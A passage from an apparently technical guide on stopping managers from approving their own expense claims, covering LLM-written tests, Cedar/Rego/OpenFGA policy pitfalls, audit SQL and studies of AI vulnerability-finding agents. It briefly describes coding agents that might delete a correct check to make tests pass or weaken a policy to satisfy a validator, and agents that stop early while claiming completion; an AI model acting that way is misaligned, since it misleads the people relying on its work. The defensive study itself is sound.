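Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty solutions to programming exercises and had the models write tests, either from the task description alone or in the same conversation after the faulty code. Tests written from the description detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written after the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests didn't close the gap. Coverage didn't explain the gap either, since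 with every model both kinds of tests ran more than 95 percent of the lines on average.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen studied 318 Java methods from real projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version. They called a test misguided if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one. When models saw the buggy code, 3.84 percent of their tests were misguided, compared with 0.46 percent when they saw the fixed code. The share of tests that detected the bug was 2.98 percent with the buggy code and 8.51 percent with the fixed code.

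A misguided test for the expense service would have Ben approve his own claim and assert that the approval succeeds. When somebody later adds the missing comparison, this test will fail, and an agent told to make the tests pass may remove the comparison.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen reduced the problem by having a model describe what the method should do and then write tests from that description without seeing the code. Detection rose to 4.50 percent, compared with 3.17 percent when the model saw both the description and the code. This approach may not help much with self-approval, because a description of the original endpoint would probably read "lets a manager approve a pending expense", which is accurate but omits the rule.

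The rule has to come from somewhere else, and Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested how much difference that makes. One model wrote small Python functions from short requests, and a second model wrote tests without seeing the functions. It wrote some tests from the request plus an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, and others from a list of the rules the function had to follow. After one or two rounds of repair, the code was correct 38 percentage points more often with the rule list. The content of the rules mattered far more than their layout. The test writer caught 2 of 30 bugs when it planned its tests without the rules, 27 when it had the rules as an ordinary paragraph, and all 30 when it had them as a checklist.

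Haeri and Ghelichi wrote most of the tasks themselves and chose requests that hid real edge cases, which favours the rule list. But a request for manager approval that omits the ban on self-approval also hides a real edge case, so telling the agent to "test the edge cases" is unlikely to be enough. The agent should write the approval tests in a new session, from the written rule, before it sees the implementation.

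### Models that work out the rule themselves

Models can often find an invariant when it is written down somewhere. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to expose them with Hypothesis tests based on the libraries' documentation. About a quarter of the bugs involved sequences or combinations of calls, as many approval faults do. Models told to use property tests found between 42.1 and 83.4 percent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2 percent, but with a more open-ended prompt it stopped after exposing a single bug. Almost all of its improvement came from being told to use Hypothesis and to test the whole documented specification, an instruction that is easy to add to a prompt.

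Results on real software depend more on human review. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent infer properties from the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages. On manual review, 56 percent of its bug reports were valid. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, filed 180 reports on databases, compilers and other large programs. Other people had already reported 44 of those bugs, and maintainers confirmed 65 of the rest. The study also found that models do worse when a program's behavior is hard to observe. An approval test has this problem if it checks only the server's responses, so it should also be able to read the stored claims.

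A model may also be better at judging a property than at writing code that satisfies it. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) reports 87.0 percent accuracy for verification and 63.0 percent for code generation. That is some reason to have an agent list approval invariants before it writes any tests, and then to make each one an explicit test target, as Quan and colleagues did for customer-service agents. Someone who knows the company's policy has to check the list. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, a model that wrote property tests without the rules caught 28 of 30 bugs but also invented requirements. For expenses, a model might add a requirement that every claim have two approvers, and its tests would then reject a service that works as intended.

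None of these studies includes a ban on self-approval. The documentation in PBT-Bench contains the invariant, but a project whose prompt omitted the ban may have no document that mentions it.

### What passing tests leave open

A team that forgets about payees when it writes the rule will probably forget them in the tests too, so every test will pass. Tests also can't detect collusion, careless approvals or wrongly assigned employee numbers.

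The state machine above sends one request at a time, so it can't produce the race in which Ben's edit arrives while the server is processing Carla's approval. Testing that race takes a separate test with two database connections. The first locks the claim the same way `approve_expense` does, the second tries to change the amount, and the test checks that the second has to wait.

Nor do the tests cover the live system, where somebody may have disabled the trigger or old self-approved claims may remain.

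Finally, a random search can miss things because by default it runs only 100 sequences of up to 50 steps, a tiny fraction of those possible. *Property testing*, from Extra CODEOWNERS, a tool that works with GitHub's code-ownership rules, explains that the tool's own Hypothesis tests search a larger set of inputs but don't prove that every input has been examined. Checking every case is feasible only for something much smaller than a whole application, such as the authorization rules alone.

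## Writing the rule as policy code

A team can check its authorization rules exhaustively if it keeps them separate from the rest of the application. With policy as code, the team writes the rules in a dedicated language, and a program called a policy engine evaluates them. `approve_expense` would then call the engine to check whether Ben may approve claim 41, instead of comparing user IDs itself.

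In Cedar, an open-source policy language that began at Amazon, each question has four parts: the principal (the user who wants to act), the action, the resource, and a context for anything else, such as the time. The engine doesn't read the expense table, so the application also has to supply the policies and the relevant data. For Ben's claim, it might send this:

```
principal:  Employee::"1042"      (Ben)
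action:     Action::"approve"
resource:   Expense::"41"
context:    {}
data:       Employee::"1042" belongs to Role::"manager"
            Expense::"41" has submitted_by = Employee::"1042"
                              payee        = Employee::"1042"
```

According to Cedar's documentation, the engine tests each policy against the request and returns Allow or Deny, along with the policies that determined the answer and any errors. The application then has to carry out or refuse the approval.

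### A Cedar policy that overrides every permission

The first policy below lets managers approve claims, and the second states the no-self-approval rule:

```
permit (principal in Role::"manager", action == Action::"approve", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { principal == resource.submitted_by || principal == resource.payee };
```

If any `forbid` policy applies, Cedar returns Deny. Otherwise it returns Allow if a `permit` policy applies, and Deny if none does. Both policies apply to Ben's request on his own claim, so Cedar denies it. The ban also holds if somebody later adds a policy that permits administrators to do everything.

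The weak point is missing data. If a policy reads an attribute that the claim doesn't have, Cedar hits an error and skips that policy. If it skips the `forbid`, only the `permit` is left. The table shows the answers Ben gets for each combination of submitter and payee.

| `submitted_by` | Payee is Ben | Payee is Carla | Payee is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Carla | Deny | Allow | Allow, with an error |
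| Missing | Allow, with an error | Allow, with an error | Allow, with an error |

Only the Allow in the center is correct. When the submitter is missing, Ben can approve even a claim that names him as the payee, because the error ends the evaluation before the engine checks the payee. Writing two separate `forbid` policies would fix that case but not the other three.

This behavior is deliberate. According to the documentation, if any error led to a denial, a mistake in a 101st policy could make an application with 100 working policies start refusing every request. In the source code of version 4.11.0 of Cedar's core library, skipping is the only error mode, and one test confirms that the answer stays Allow when a `forbid` reads a missing value. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example in which a `forbid` should block connections from outside a particular network to an administrative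 endpoint. The application omits the key `viaAdminNetwork` for outside connections instead of setting it to false, so the `forbid` fails and the engine allows the connections.

A schema, which lists the types of data and their attributes, prevents much of this:

```
entity Role;
entity Employee in [Role];
entity Expense { submitted_by: Employee, payee: Employee };
action approve appliesTo { principal: [Employee], resource: [Expense] };
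```

The schema requires both attributes of a claim. Cedar's validator checks policies against the schema and rejects any that misspell an attribute or read an optional one without first checking that it exists. But validation is optional and happens separately from requests, so a validated `forbid` can still fail if the application sends a claim without a submitter. To catch that, the application also has to check its data against the schema, though this check won't detect that claim 41 is missing from the data. Cerbos, a different engine, can check attributes against a schema on every request (*Attribute schema*).

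Checking the data also catches a fault that produces no error. If the application sends the submitter as the text `"1042"` instead of `Employee::"1042"`, Cedar treats the two as unequal, so the `forbid` doesn't apply to Ben.

When an attribute is optional, the usual repair is a `has` test, as in `resource has submitted_by && principal == resource.submitted_by`. This is safe in a `permit`, which then grants nothing if the attribute is missing. In a `forbid` it is dangerous. The condition becomes false for a claim without a submitter, so the ban doesn't apply, and the diagnostics no longer contain an error that might alert someone. A coding agent could easily make this change to satisfy the validator. The safe version forbids approval unless the claim has both attributes and neither names the user:

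```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
unless {
  resource has submitted_by && resource has payee &&
  principal != resource.submitted_by && principal != resource.payee
};
```

This policy returns Deny everywhere in the table except the center. The application should also refuse an Allow that comes with errors, an option One Cloud Please suggests.

### Undefined values in Rego

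Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is an engine that evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. Its input is a JSON document, so the application can send the user and the claim together:

```rego
package expenses

default allow := false

allow if {
    "manager" in input.user.roles
    input.user.id != input.expense.submitted_by
    input.user.id != input.expense.payee
}
```

All three conditions must be true. If the input omits `submitted_by`, that field's value is undefined. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that a comparison with an undefined value is itself undefined, even with `!=`. The rule therefore doesn't grant approval, and the `default` line makes the answer false.

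A programmer might instead write the ban as a separate rule:

```rego
allow if {
    "manager" in input.user.roles
    not deny
}

deny if input.user.id == input.expense.submitted_by
deny if input.user.id == input.expense.payee
```

In this version, a missing submitter no longer blocks approval. The first `deny` rule is undefined and blocks nothing, so OPA lets Ben approve the claim as long as the payee is someone else. The table compares the two versions when Ben tries to approve a claim payable to Carla.

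| `submitted_by` in the input | `allow` rule with `!=` | `deny` rule with `==` |
|---|---|---|
| `"1042"` (Ben) | Refused | Refused |
| `"1077"` (Ana) | Accepted | Accepted |
| Field missing | Refused | Accepted |
| `null` | Accepted | Accepted |

The last row matters because a service that converts a database row to JSON will usually send an empty column as `null`. Unlike SQL, Rego treats `null` as an ordinary value, so it counts as different from Ben's ID. Adding an `is_string` test for each of the three IDs to the first version fixes this. The tests also stop OPA from treating the number 1042 and the text `"1042"` as two different people.

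Rego has no built-in equivalent of Cedar's `forbid`. OPA combines rules of the same name with "or", so if someone adds `allow if "admin" in input.user.roles`, an administrator can approve his own claim under either version. To keep new permissions from bypassing the ban, the team can put all permissions in a rule called `may_approve` and have the application query a second rule that requires both `may_approve` and the tests on the submitter and payee.

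### An OpenFGA relation that leaves out the submitter

OpenFGA works from stored relationships, such as "employee 1042 is the submitter of expense 41". Its model defines who can approve by starting with the company's managers and removing the people who must not:

```
model
  schema 1.1

type user

type company
  relations
    define manager: [user]

type expense
  relations
    define company: [company]
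    define submitter: [user]
    define payee: [user]
    define excluded: submitter or payee
    define can_approve: manager from company but not excluded
```

The application checks whether `user:1042` has the relation `can_approve` to `expense:41`. The rule is shorter in this language than in the other two, and the exclusion is easy to see in the last line.

OpenFGA also depends the most on complete data. If the application never stored a submitter for claim 41, the `excluded` relation doesn't contain Ben, and he can approve the claim unless he is recorded as the payee. OpenFGA reports no error, since the model can't require every expense to have a submitter. The submitter can be missing if the service crashes after saving the claim in its own database but before sending the relationship to OpenFGA. It is safer to read the submitter and payee from the claim's row and send them with each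 check, which OpenFGA supports, and to have the database reject empty values in those columns.

### Proving that no request gets through

Random tests try only some of the possible requests, but an automated analysis of the policies can cover them all. It translates the policies into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. For the expense service, the question would be:

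```
Is there a user p, a claim e and a context c such that
    (p = e.submitted_by  or  p = e.payee)
    and the engine returns Allow for (p, approve, e, c)?
```

If the solver finds such a combination, it is an example of the flaw. If the solver proves that none exists, the policies never let a submitter or payee approve. With the safe `forbid`, the proof is short enough to do by hand. Cedar returns Allow only if no `forbid` applies, and this one applies whenever the user is the submitter or payee. The proof doesn't depend on the permits, so adding more can't change the result.

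The first `forbid` shows how much such a proof can depend on its assumptions. If the analysis allows incomplete claims, it will find one with no submitter and Ben as payee. If it assumes all data follows the schema, so that every claim has both attributes, it will find nothing, even though the live service might still send an incomplete claim.

A team can check policies this small without a solver. The policies test only whether the user is a manager and whether each of two fields names the user, names someone else or is missing. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases, and every correctly typed request behaves like one of them. A script can run all 18 through the engine. The safe policy allows one, and the policy with the first `forbid` allows five. A solver becomes more useful once policies also depend on amounts, departments and delegates.

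A proof about the policies doesn't cover code that bypasses them, such as a general edit endpoint like Dolibarr's. It also depends on the application sending accurate data, so it doesn't rule out a forged submitter or a second login with a different employee number. The claim must not change between the engine's decision and the saving of the approval, so the service still needs the lock and the version check.

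Cedar's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that validated policies avoid most kinds of error when the data follows the schema. They then test the production engine against their Lean model. But validation doesn't establish that the policies are the ones the company wanted. A policy set with the managers' `permit` and no `forbid` passes validation but has the same flaw as the original approve endpoint. According to Cedar's security page, users are responsible for writing correct policies.

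### How well models write policies

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested a kind of condition close to the one a rule against self-approval needs. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), they had an unspecified version of Claude translate 372 English access rules into Rego in two ways. One used a single prompt, and the other used a pipeline that split each rule into parts such as subject, action, resource and condition, generated the code from them, and returned errors to the model for up to three rounds of correction. They counted a policy as correct if it compiled and passed a style checker and automatically generated tests.

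The pipeline produced correct policies for 50.3 percent of the rules, compared with 15.3 percent for the single prompt. The difference arose mostly because the single prompt produced no code for 295 of the 372 rules. Where both methods produced code, 90.9 percent of the pipeline's policies and 74.0 percent of the single prompt's were correct.

The pipeline also has a guardrail for ownership. If a rule contains a phrase such as "their own records" and the code doesn't compare the owner with the user, the pipeline sends the model an error. The single prompt omitted the comparison in three of the five policies with such rules, and the pipeline omitted it in none. With only five policies, however, a method that fails 45 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. The experiment also compares the single prompt with the whole pipeline, so it can't show how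 much the guardrail contributed.

For self-approval, a bigger limitation is that the guardrail depends on the rule's wording. "Managers may approve expenses" doesn't mention ownership, so nothing would prompt the model to add the missing comparison. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also describe models turning "the assigned nurse" into a check for the nurse role. As in Ben's case, a role check replaces a relational one. For five of eight prohibitions, the single prompt didn't produce a correct deny rule, and the generated policy often relied on default refusal alone. Default refusal can't stop Ben, because he already has permission to approve as a manager.

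In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models work out the rules from existing projects. They collected 228 GitHub repositories, of which 53 use Cedar, 75 use OpenFGA and 100 use Rego. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote policies from each project's code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' own policies. The two models then repaired their policies using the validators' error messages. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 read the same material and wrote test requests with expected answers.

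| Language | Valid policies after repair | Agreement with the expected answers | Sampled tests judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

Nearly all the policies were valid, but the Cedar and Rego policies' decisions differed from the expected ones far more often than the OpenFGA policies' did. Some disagreements must come from errors in the tests, since reviewers found mistakes in the 390 they sampled. OpenFGA scored high partly because its tests were easier. About 82 percent of them depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. The tests also missed parts of the policies. For Cedar, each test model covered only 56 to 70 percent of the rules.

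The developers' own policies often failed validation too, at rates from 40.6 percent for OpenFGA to 55.7 percent for Cedar. A policy can fail validation without making wrong decisions. In one OpenFGA project that Mostofa and colleagues examined, adding a small configuration file made all the policy files valid.

This method could carry self-approval over into the new policies. The model is instructed to follow the code when it conflicts with the comments or documentation, so if the README bans self-approval but the approve endpoint checks only the manager role, the model may write a policy that lets Ben approve his own claim. If nothing in the project mentions the ban, the tests will probably omit it too, and the policy will pass them. One published repair adds a `has` test to a Cedar policy after a validator error, which is right for the permission in the example but would weaken a `forbid`.

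Neither study reports results for self-approval. Models seem able to produce valid policies, and in *Reparo* a policy and its tests took about five minutes and cost $0.55 to $1.57 per repository. Models still need the rule in writing, and someone should check how the resulting policy handles missing attributes.

### An engine or a database constraint

A single small expense service probably doesn't need a policy engine for this rule. The database constraints take only a few lines of SQL, while a policy engine would require the team to learn another language, keep a schema or model in sync with the database, and assemble the right data for every request. As the tables above show, each of those steps can give Ben a new way to approve his own claim.

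A policy engine makes more sense when several applications share the same rules, or when approvals depend on delegates, departments and limits that change often. Unlike a `CHECK` constraint, a policy can use any data the application sends, including the user's role. Finance staff may also find it easier to review one file of policies than code scattered across several services. Amazon's hosted service for Cedar can enforce part of that review through the strict mode described in AWS's *ValidationSettings*, which can block a new or edited policy that fails validation.

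A company that adopts a policy engine should keep the database constraints too. If a new endpoint doesn't call the engine, the database will still reject a row that names Ben as both submitter and approver.

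## Finding self-approval in existing code and records

Many companies already run approval features that nobody has checked for self-approval. A reviewer can list every statement that can set an item to approved, trace each to the check that guards it, and then try to approve an item from the account that submitted it. These steps show whether self-approval is possible now. To find out whether it has already happened, the reviewer can search past records for items approved by the people who submitted them.

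### Every statement that can approve a claim

Searching the code for `status = "approved"` finds the approve endpoint and probably bulk approval. It misses an edit endpoint that works like this:

```python
for field, value in body.items():
    setattr(expense, field, value)
```

These lines copy every field in the request into the claim, so a request can approve the claim even though the word "approved" doesn't appear in the code. Dolibarr's edit endpoint had this fault, and CodeAnt AI found it by asking whether an ordinary edit could have the same result as the protected approve action. A reviewer should therefore look for everything that writes to the `expenses` table, including raw SQL, import scripts, scheduled jobs and admin pages that a framework generates.

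Some writes may come from programs outside the project, such as a payroll tool with its own database login. PostgreSQL can list the logins with permission to update the `status` column, and someone should be able to explain why each one needs it. On a test copy, a trigger can log the SQL statement behind every status change while testers work through the app, though it will miss a job that runs only at year end.

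The list should include statements that change what the check compares. If Ben can edit `submitted_by`, his own role or the list of approvers, a correct comparison won't stop him from approving his own submission. GitLab's *Merge Request Approval Process*, an issue closed in 2020, describes how authors could get around a ban on approving their own merge requests by editing a merge request's settings to make themselves its only approver.

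For each statement, the reviewer works backward to every request or job that can reach it and notes what the code checks on the way. For an expense service that has grown since the first version, the notes might look like this:

| Statement | Who can reach it | Check on the way | Does it stop Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve endpoint | Any logged-in user | Manager role and pending status | No |
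| Edit endpoint | Any logged-in user | The user submitted the claim | No, because the claim is his |
| Bulk approval | Any logged-in user | Manager role; calls `can_approve` but ignores the result | No |
| Overnight job | Anyone who can add to its queue | None | No |
| Import script | Finance staff with access to the server | None | Only if he lacks that access |

For bulk approval, finding the call to `can_approve` isn't enough. The reviewer has to confirm that the code stops when it returns false.

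### One account with both rights

People make mistakes when they trace code, so the reviewer should also try to break the rule. The reviewer needs a test copy of the system with the live settings, roles and database constraints, and an account that can both submit and approve. The reviewer files a claim payable to that account's owner and tries to approve it through every path on the list. As in the negative tests, another manager then approves the claim to show that approval works.

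Copying a real manager's permissions is better than inventing a test role. Over the years, an administrator may have given managers extra rights that the developers never planned for, and those rights may allow self-approval in another way. If the company has administrators who file expenses, the reviewer should repeat the attempt as an administrator.

### Queries for past approvals

After the Horilla flaw became public, SentinelOne, a security company, advised users to upgrade and then check every document approved since they installed the faulty version. For the expense service, the query would be:

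```sql
SELECT id, submitted_by, payee, approved_by, approved_at, amount
  FROM expenses
 WHERE status IN ('approved', 'paid')
   AND (approved_by IN (submitted_by, payee)
        OR submitted_by IS NULL OR payee IS NULL
        OR approved_by IS NULL OR approved_at IS NULL);
```

The last two lines find rows with missing values, which the comparison alone could skip. A missing time can itself suggest that an approval was forced. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-71509*, a vulnerability database entry, approvals forced through Dolibarr's edit endpoint had no approval timestamp.

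This query won't connect Ben's two logins. If a table called `accounts` links each login to an employee number, the reviewer can compare those numbers instead:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT e.id, e.submitted_by, e.payee, e.approved_by
  FROM expenses e
  JOIN accounts checker ON checker.user_id = e.approved_by
  JOIN accounts maker   ON maker.user_id IN (e.submitted_by, e.payee)
 WHERE e.status IN ('approved', 'paid')
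   AND checker.employee_id = maker.employee_id;
```

Accounts without an employee number drop out of the result, so someone has to check them separately. Those that share an email address or phone number with another account are a good place to start.

Delegation is harder to check if the service records Ben as the approver whenever Ana acts for him. The claim then doesn't show who pressed the button. A record of delegations at least narrows the search to claims that Ana could have approved for herself:

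```sql
SELECT e.id, d.owner, d.deputy, e.approved_at
  FROM expenses e
  JOIN delegations d ON d.owner = e.approved_by
   AND e.approved_at >= d.starts AND e.approved_at < d.ends
 WHERE e.status IN ('approved', 'paid')
   AND d.deputy IN (e.submitted_by, e.payee);
```

Ben may have approved some of these himself while on leave, and only the server's login records can show whether he did. If Ana approved one of Ben's own claims in his name, the first query already returns it because the row lists Ben as both submitter and approver.

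The last query looks for two people who approve nearly all of each other's claims:

```sql
WITH pairs AS (
  SELECT submitted_by AS maker, approved_by AS checker,
         count(*) AS claims, sum(amount) AS total
    FROM expenses
   WHERE status IN ('approved', 'paid')
   GROUP BY submitted_by, approved_by
), shares AS (
  SELECT *, claims / sum(claims) OVER (PARTITION BY maker) AS share
    FROM pairs
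)
SELECT a.maker, a.checker, a.claims, a.total,
       b.claims AS claims_back, b.total AS total_back
  FROM shares a
  JOIN shares b ON b.maker = a.checker AND b.checker = a.maker
 WHERE a.maker < a.checker
   AND a.claims >= 5   AND b.claims >= 5
   AND a.share  >= 0.9 AND b.share  >= 0.9;
```

The thresholds of five claims and 90 percent are arbitrary, and what a match means depends on how the company assigns approvers. With only two managers, each has to approve the other's claims. With five managers, if one of Ben's four colleagues is picked at random for each claim, the chance that the same one handles ten in a row is 4 × (1/4)^10, or about 1 in 260,000. But people don't choose at random, and Ben may ask whoever sits next to him. A match is more suspicious where claims go up the reporting line, because two people can't be each other's boss. The query also misses a ring of three, in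 which Ben approves Carla's claims, Carla approves Dora's and Dora approves Ben's.

### Reading the results

Finding no self-approvals in the records doesn't show that the control exists. Suppose the records hold 2,000 claims, of which managers filed 60. If managers who can approve their own claims do so 1 percent of the time, the chance of finding no self-approvals is 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. The other 1,940 claims add no evidence, since the people who filed them couldn't approve anything. Managers may also have refrained out of honesty, or because the page happened to send their claims to someone else. These queries also miss approvals forged in Carla's name. Only the attempt with one account tests what the software allows.

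Nor does a self-approved claim show fraud. Ben may have been the only manager at work that week, with a genuine hotel bill. The company may allow self-approval below a limit, or an import may have copied the submitter into `approved_by` for old claims that someone else had signed on paper. If the row is accurate and no exception applies, it does show that at least one path lacked the control at the time. Someone other than Ben should then compare the claim with the receipt and find out which path he used. (An auditor's use of these results comes later.)

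### Comparing an event log with the required process

A claim's row holds only its latest state, so a later approval can hide an earlier one. An event log, which records each step separately, keeps both:

| Time | Event on claim 41 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Submit | Ben |
| Monday 09:05 | Approve | Ben |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Pay | Payment job |
| Wednesday 14:00 | Reopen | Ben |
| Wednesday 15:00 | Approve | Carla |

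After Wednesday, the row lists Carla as the approver, and none of the queries above would return it. The log shows that the company paid on Ben's approval alone.

Conformance checking compares an event log with a model of the process a company requires. Replay methods go through each item's events in order and report any step the model doesn't allow at that point. Alignment methods find the permitted sequence closest to the recorded one and report where the two differ. Checking the four-eyes principle requires a model that also specifies which steps different people must perform. A model that covers only the order of steps would accept both Monday's and Tuesday's events, because submit, approve and pay is the correct order whoever performs the steps.

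A difference may mean that the model is out of date or that staff had a good reason to depart from it, as in an emergency override. The results are also only as reliable as the names in the log. If the server takes the approver's name from the browser, Ben can forge that entry as well.

### Why pattern-based scanners miss the flaw

Scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep search source code for known problems. They work well on SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input changes a database command. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rule for this flaw names the functions that read input and the functions that run SQL, and the scanner reports unsafe paths between them. The same rule works in any application that uses those functions.

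The approve endpoint has no unsafe path of this kind. It loads a row, checks a role and saves three fields, all with harmless functions, and nothing marks where the code should compare the approver with the requester. The same code would be correct in an application whose owner allowed self-approval. This helps explain why Snyk found none of the 74 flaws in ProjectDiscovery's comparison.

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines. One function changed how long libvirt waits for a reply from a virtual machine, but it didn't refuse users with read-only access. Each line was correct on its own, so the mistake was apparent only to someone who knew that comparable libvirt functions refuse those users.

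A team that knows its own rule can write a scanner pattern for it. If all approvals should go through `approve_expense`, this Semgrep rule reports direct assignments elsewhere:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: approval-outside-approve-expense
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Only approve_expense may set a claim to approved.
    patterns:
      - pattern: $CLAIM.status = "approved"
      - pattern-not-inside: |
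          def approve_expense(...):
              ...
```

It still misses the edit endpoint's `setattr` and any raw SQL. General rules can be written for widely used products that have a setting for self-approval. For example, OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, publishes a rule that flags code repositories whose settings let people approve their own changes.

### Tools that reason about missing checks

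ABSENTIA uses language models to work out what an application should refuse. Agents first map the application's routes (combinations of method and address, such as `POST /expenses/41/approve`) and the code behind them. For each route, an agent then lists the properties the route should guarantee, looks for the code that enforces each property, and tries to describe a request that violates the property but that the server would accept.

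Duarte and colleagues tested the tool on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. Another language model then checked a sample of the agents' reports against the code.

| Method | Flaws found, of 30 | Average reports per flaw tested | Reports the checking model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | Not given | Not checked |
| Semgrep | 0 | 213 | Not checked |
| One agent, free to explore | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
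| Agents that take one route at a time | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| Full ABSENTIA | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Most of the gain came from making agents read every route. The agent that was free to explore had 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it treated the task as complete and stopped. The full method adds a step that looks for a request that breaks a stated property, which cut the number of reports by a third. It is less clear whether this step made the reports more accurate, because a human reviewer confirmed 42 percent of a sample from the full method and 43 percent from the version without it. ABSENTIA found 19 flaws but also reported two of them in the corrected versions of the code, which leaves 17 detections without that error.

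The median run cost $44, or about 20 cents per route, so a run on a service with 20 routes might cost around $4. That is cheap compared with a person's time, but someone would still have to discard more than half of the reports.

These results are for access control in general, and self-approval may be harder. ABSENTIA looks for what a low-privilege user can do beyond their permissions, whereas Ben misuses a role he properly holds. It also infers the rules from the application's code, which may contain no trace of this one. A team that has the rule in writing can give it to the agent and keep the route-by-route method:

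```text
Rule: nobody may approve a claim that they submitted or that pays them.

Read the code for the route below and everything it calls. Describe a
request from a manager that would leave the manager's own claim approved.
If you find none, quote the line that refuses it and explain how every
path through this route reaches that line.
```

Duarte and colleagues didn't test a version that supplied the rule. Supplying it should help, because a written rule made models much better at finding bugs in the testing experiments.

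Antaeus analyzes C and C++ programs. It ranks functions by how likely they are to matter for security, gives a model the surrounding code and a project summary, and has the model list the conditions each sensitive operation requires. It found 20 of 35 known access control and data exposure flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, and 14 with GPT-5.4. Armillotta and colleagues report that general coding agents found substantially fewer.

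Antaeus could miss self-approval because of how it reduces false alarms. It compares each suspected flaw with similar code in the project and drops concerns that recur throughout. This works for libvirt, where other functions had the check that the flawed code lacked. But if a company's expense, refund and leave features all let managers approve their own items, the omission would look like the project's normal practice.

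*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can trace a flaw through a large project, as the reviewer does when working backward from a statement. The benchmark has 184 published advisories from 23 projects. The agents were given each advisory's description, so they knew what kind of flaw to look for. They had to find where a request enters the program and where the unsafe operation or missing check is. On the 31 hardest advisories, with paths of at least nine steps, the best of nine combinations of model and agent software located seven (22.6 percent).

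Even when Ji and colleagues gave the agents the unsafe operation, the best combination found only 18.6 percent of the entry points that lead to it. The scoring was strict, requiring an answer within five lines of the right place, and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Paths in a small expense service are also usually shorter than those in the study. Still, a reviewer who asks an agent to list the ways to reach an approval should check that list against the application's own list of routes.

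Finding the right code is often not enough. ABSENTIA had mapped the vulnerable route for eight of the 11 flaws it missed, but the agent that read the code didn't report them. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of 132 business-logic flaws in running applications, also attributes failures more to difficulty combining users, permissions, state and workflow into a request that breaks a rule than to difficulty exploring the interface. Self-approval requires a simple combination of this kind.

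### Published flaws in established products

Vulnerability databases contain several cases of self-approval besides Dolibarr's. Devolutions Server, which companies use to control access to passwords and sensitive accounts, has had one in each of three years. Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-6512* (2024) describes users "with permissions" who could approve their own requests for privileged access. The entry doesn't specify which permissions, but if it means permission to approve, the flaw is the same as in Ben's case.

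The next year's flaw was broader. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-11957 Detail*, a basic user could approve their own and other people's temporary access requests by sending crafted requests to the server. Devolutions fixed it in version 2025.2.14.0, but the status endpoint flaw described earlier followed in 2026. The short descriptions don't show whether the three flaws had a common cause, but the flaws do suggest that a team fixing one approval path should review the others at the same time.

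The documents affected by the Horilla flaw could include credentials and certifications, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24039*, so an employee could have approved proof of their own qualifications.

Databases sort such flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of types of software weakness. Self-approval has ended up under several of them:

| Class | What it covers | Self-approval case |
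|---|---|---|
| CWE-862, missing authorization | The software makes no authorization check | None of the cases here |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | The software makes a check, but not correctly | Devolutions Server, 2024 |
| CWE-285, improper authorization | Either of the above | None of the cases here |
| CWE-639, bypass through a user-controlled key | A user reaches someone else's record by changing its identifier | Devolutions Server, 2025 |
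| CWE-284, improper access control | A broader class that includes authorization | Horilla, 2026 |

The original approve endpoint fits CWE-863 best, because it checks Ben's role but not his relation to the claim. Checkmarx's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* puts the 2025 Devolutions flaw under CWE-639, which fits approving other people's requests better than approving one's own.

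None of these classes is specific to self-approval, and they are too large to read through. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 14,591 vulnerabilities under CWE-862, and GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 2,840 under CWE-285. Searching descriptions for phrases such as "self-approve" and "own request" works better. Severity scores aren't a reliable filter either. MITRE's record gives the Horilla flaw 4.3 out of 10, a medium score that a busy team might leave for later.

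Databases also miss cases that companies treat as ordinary product changes. Harness's software-delivery tools let users request an exemption for a vulnerability found in security tests. In *Prevent user from approving the request exemption*, a customer writing as Skinny Grasshopper pointed out that requesters could approve their own exemptions, and argued that even a project administrator shouldn't be able to approve their own. Harness scheduled the change for May to July 2024 and later marked it complete.

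Some of these products may include generated code, but the omission can occur without it. GitLab's users reported the editable approver list by 2020, before coding agents were in use. Checkmarx's *Incorrect Authorization* describes another GitLab flaw, assigned an identifier in 2021 but present since version 9.4, that let the author of a merge request approve it even after losing access to the project.

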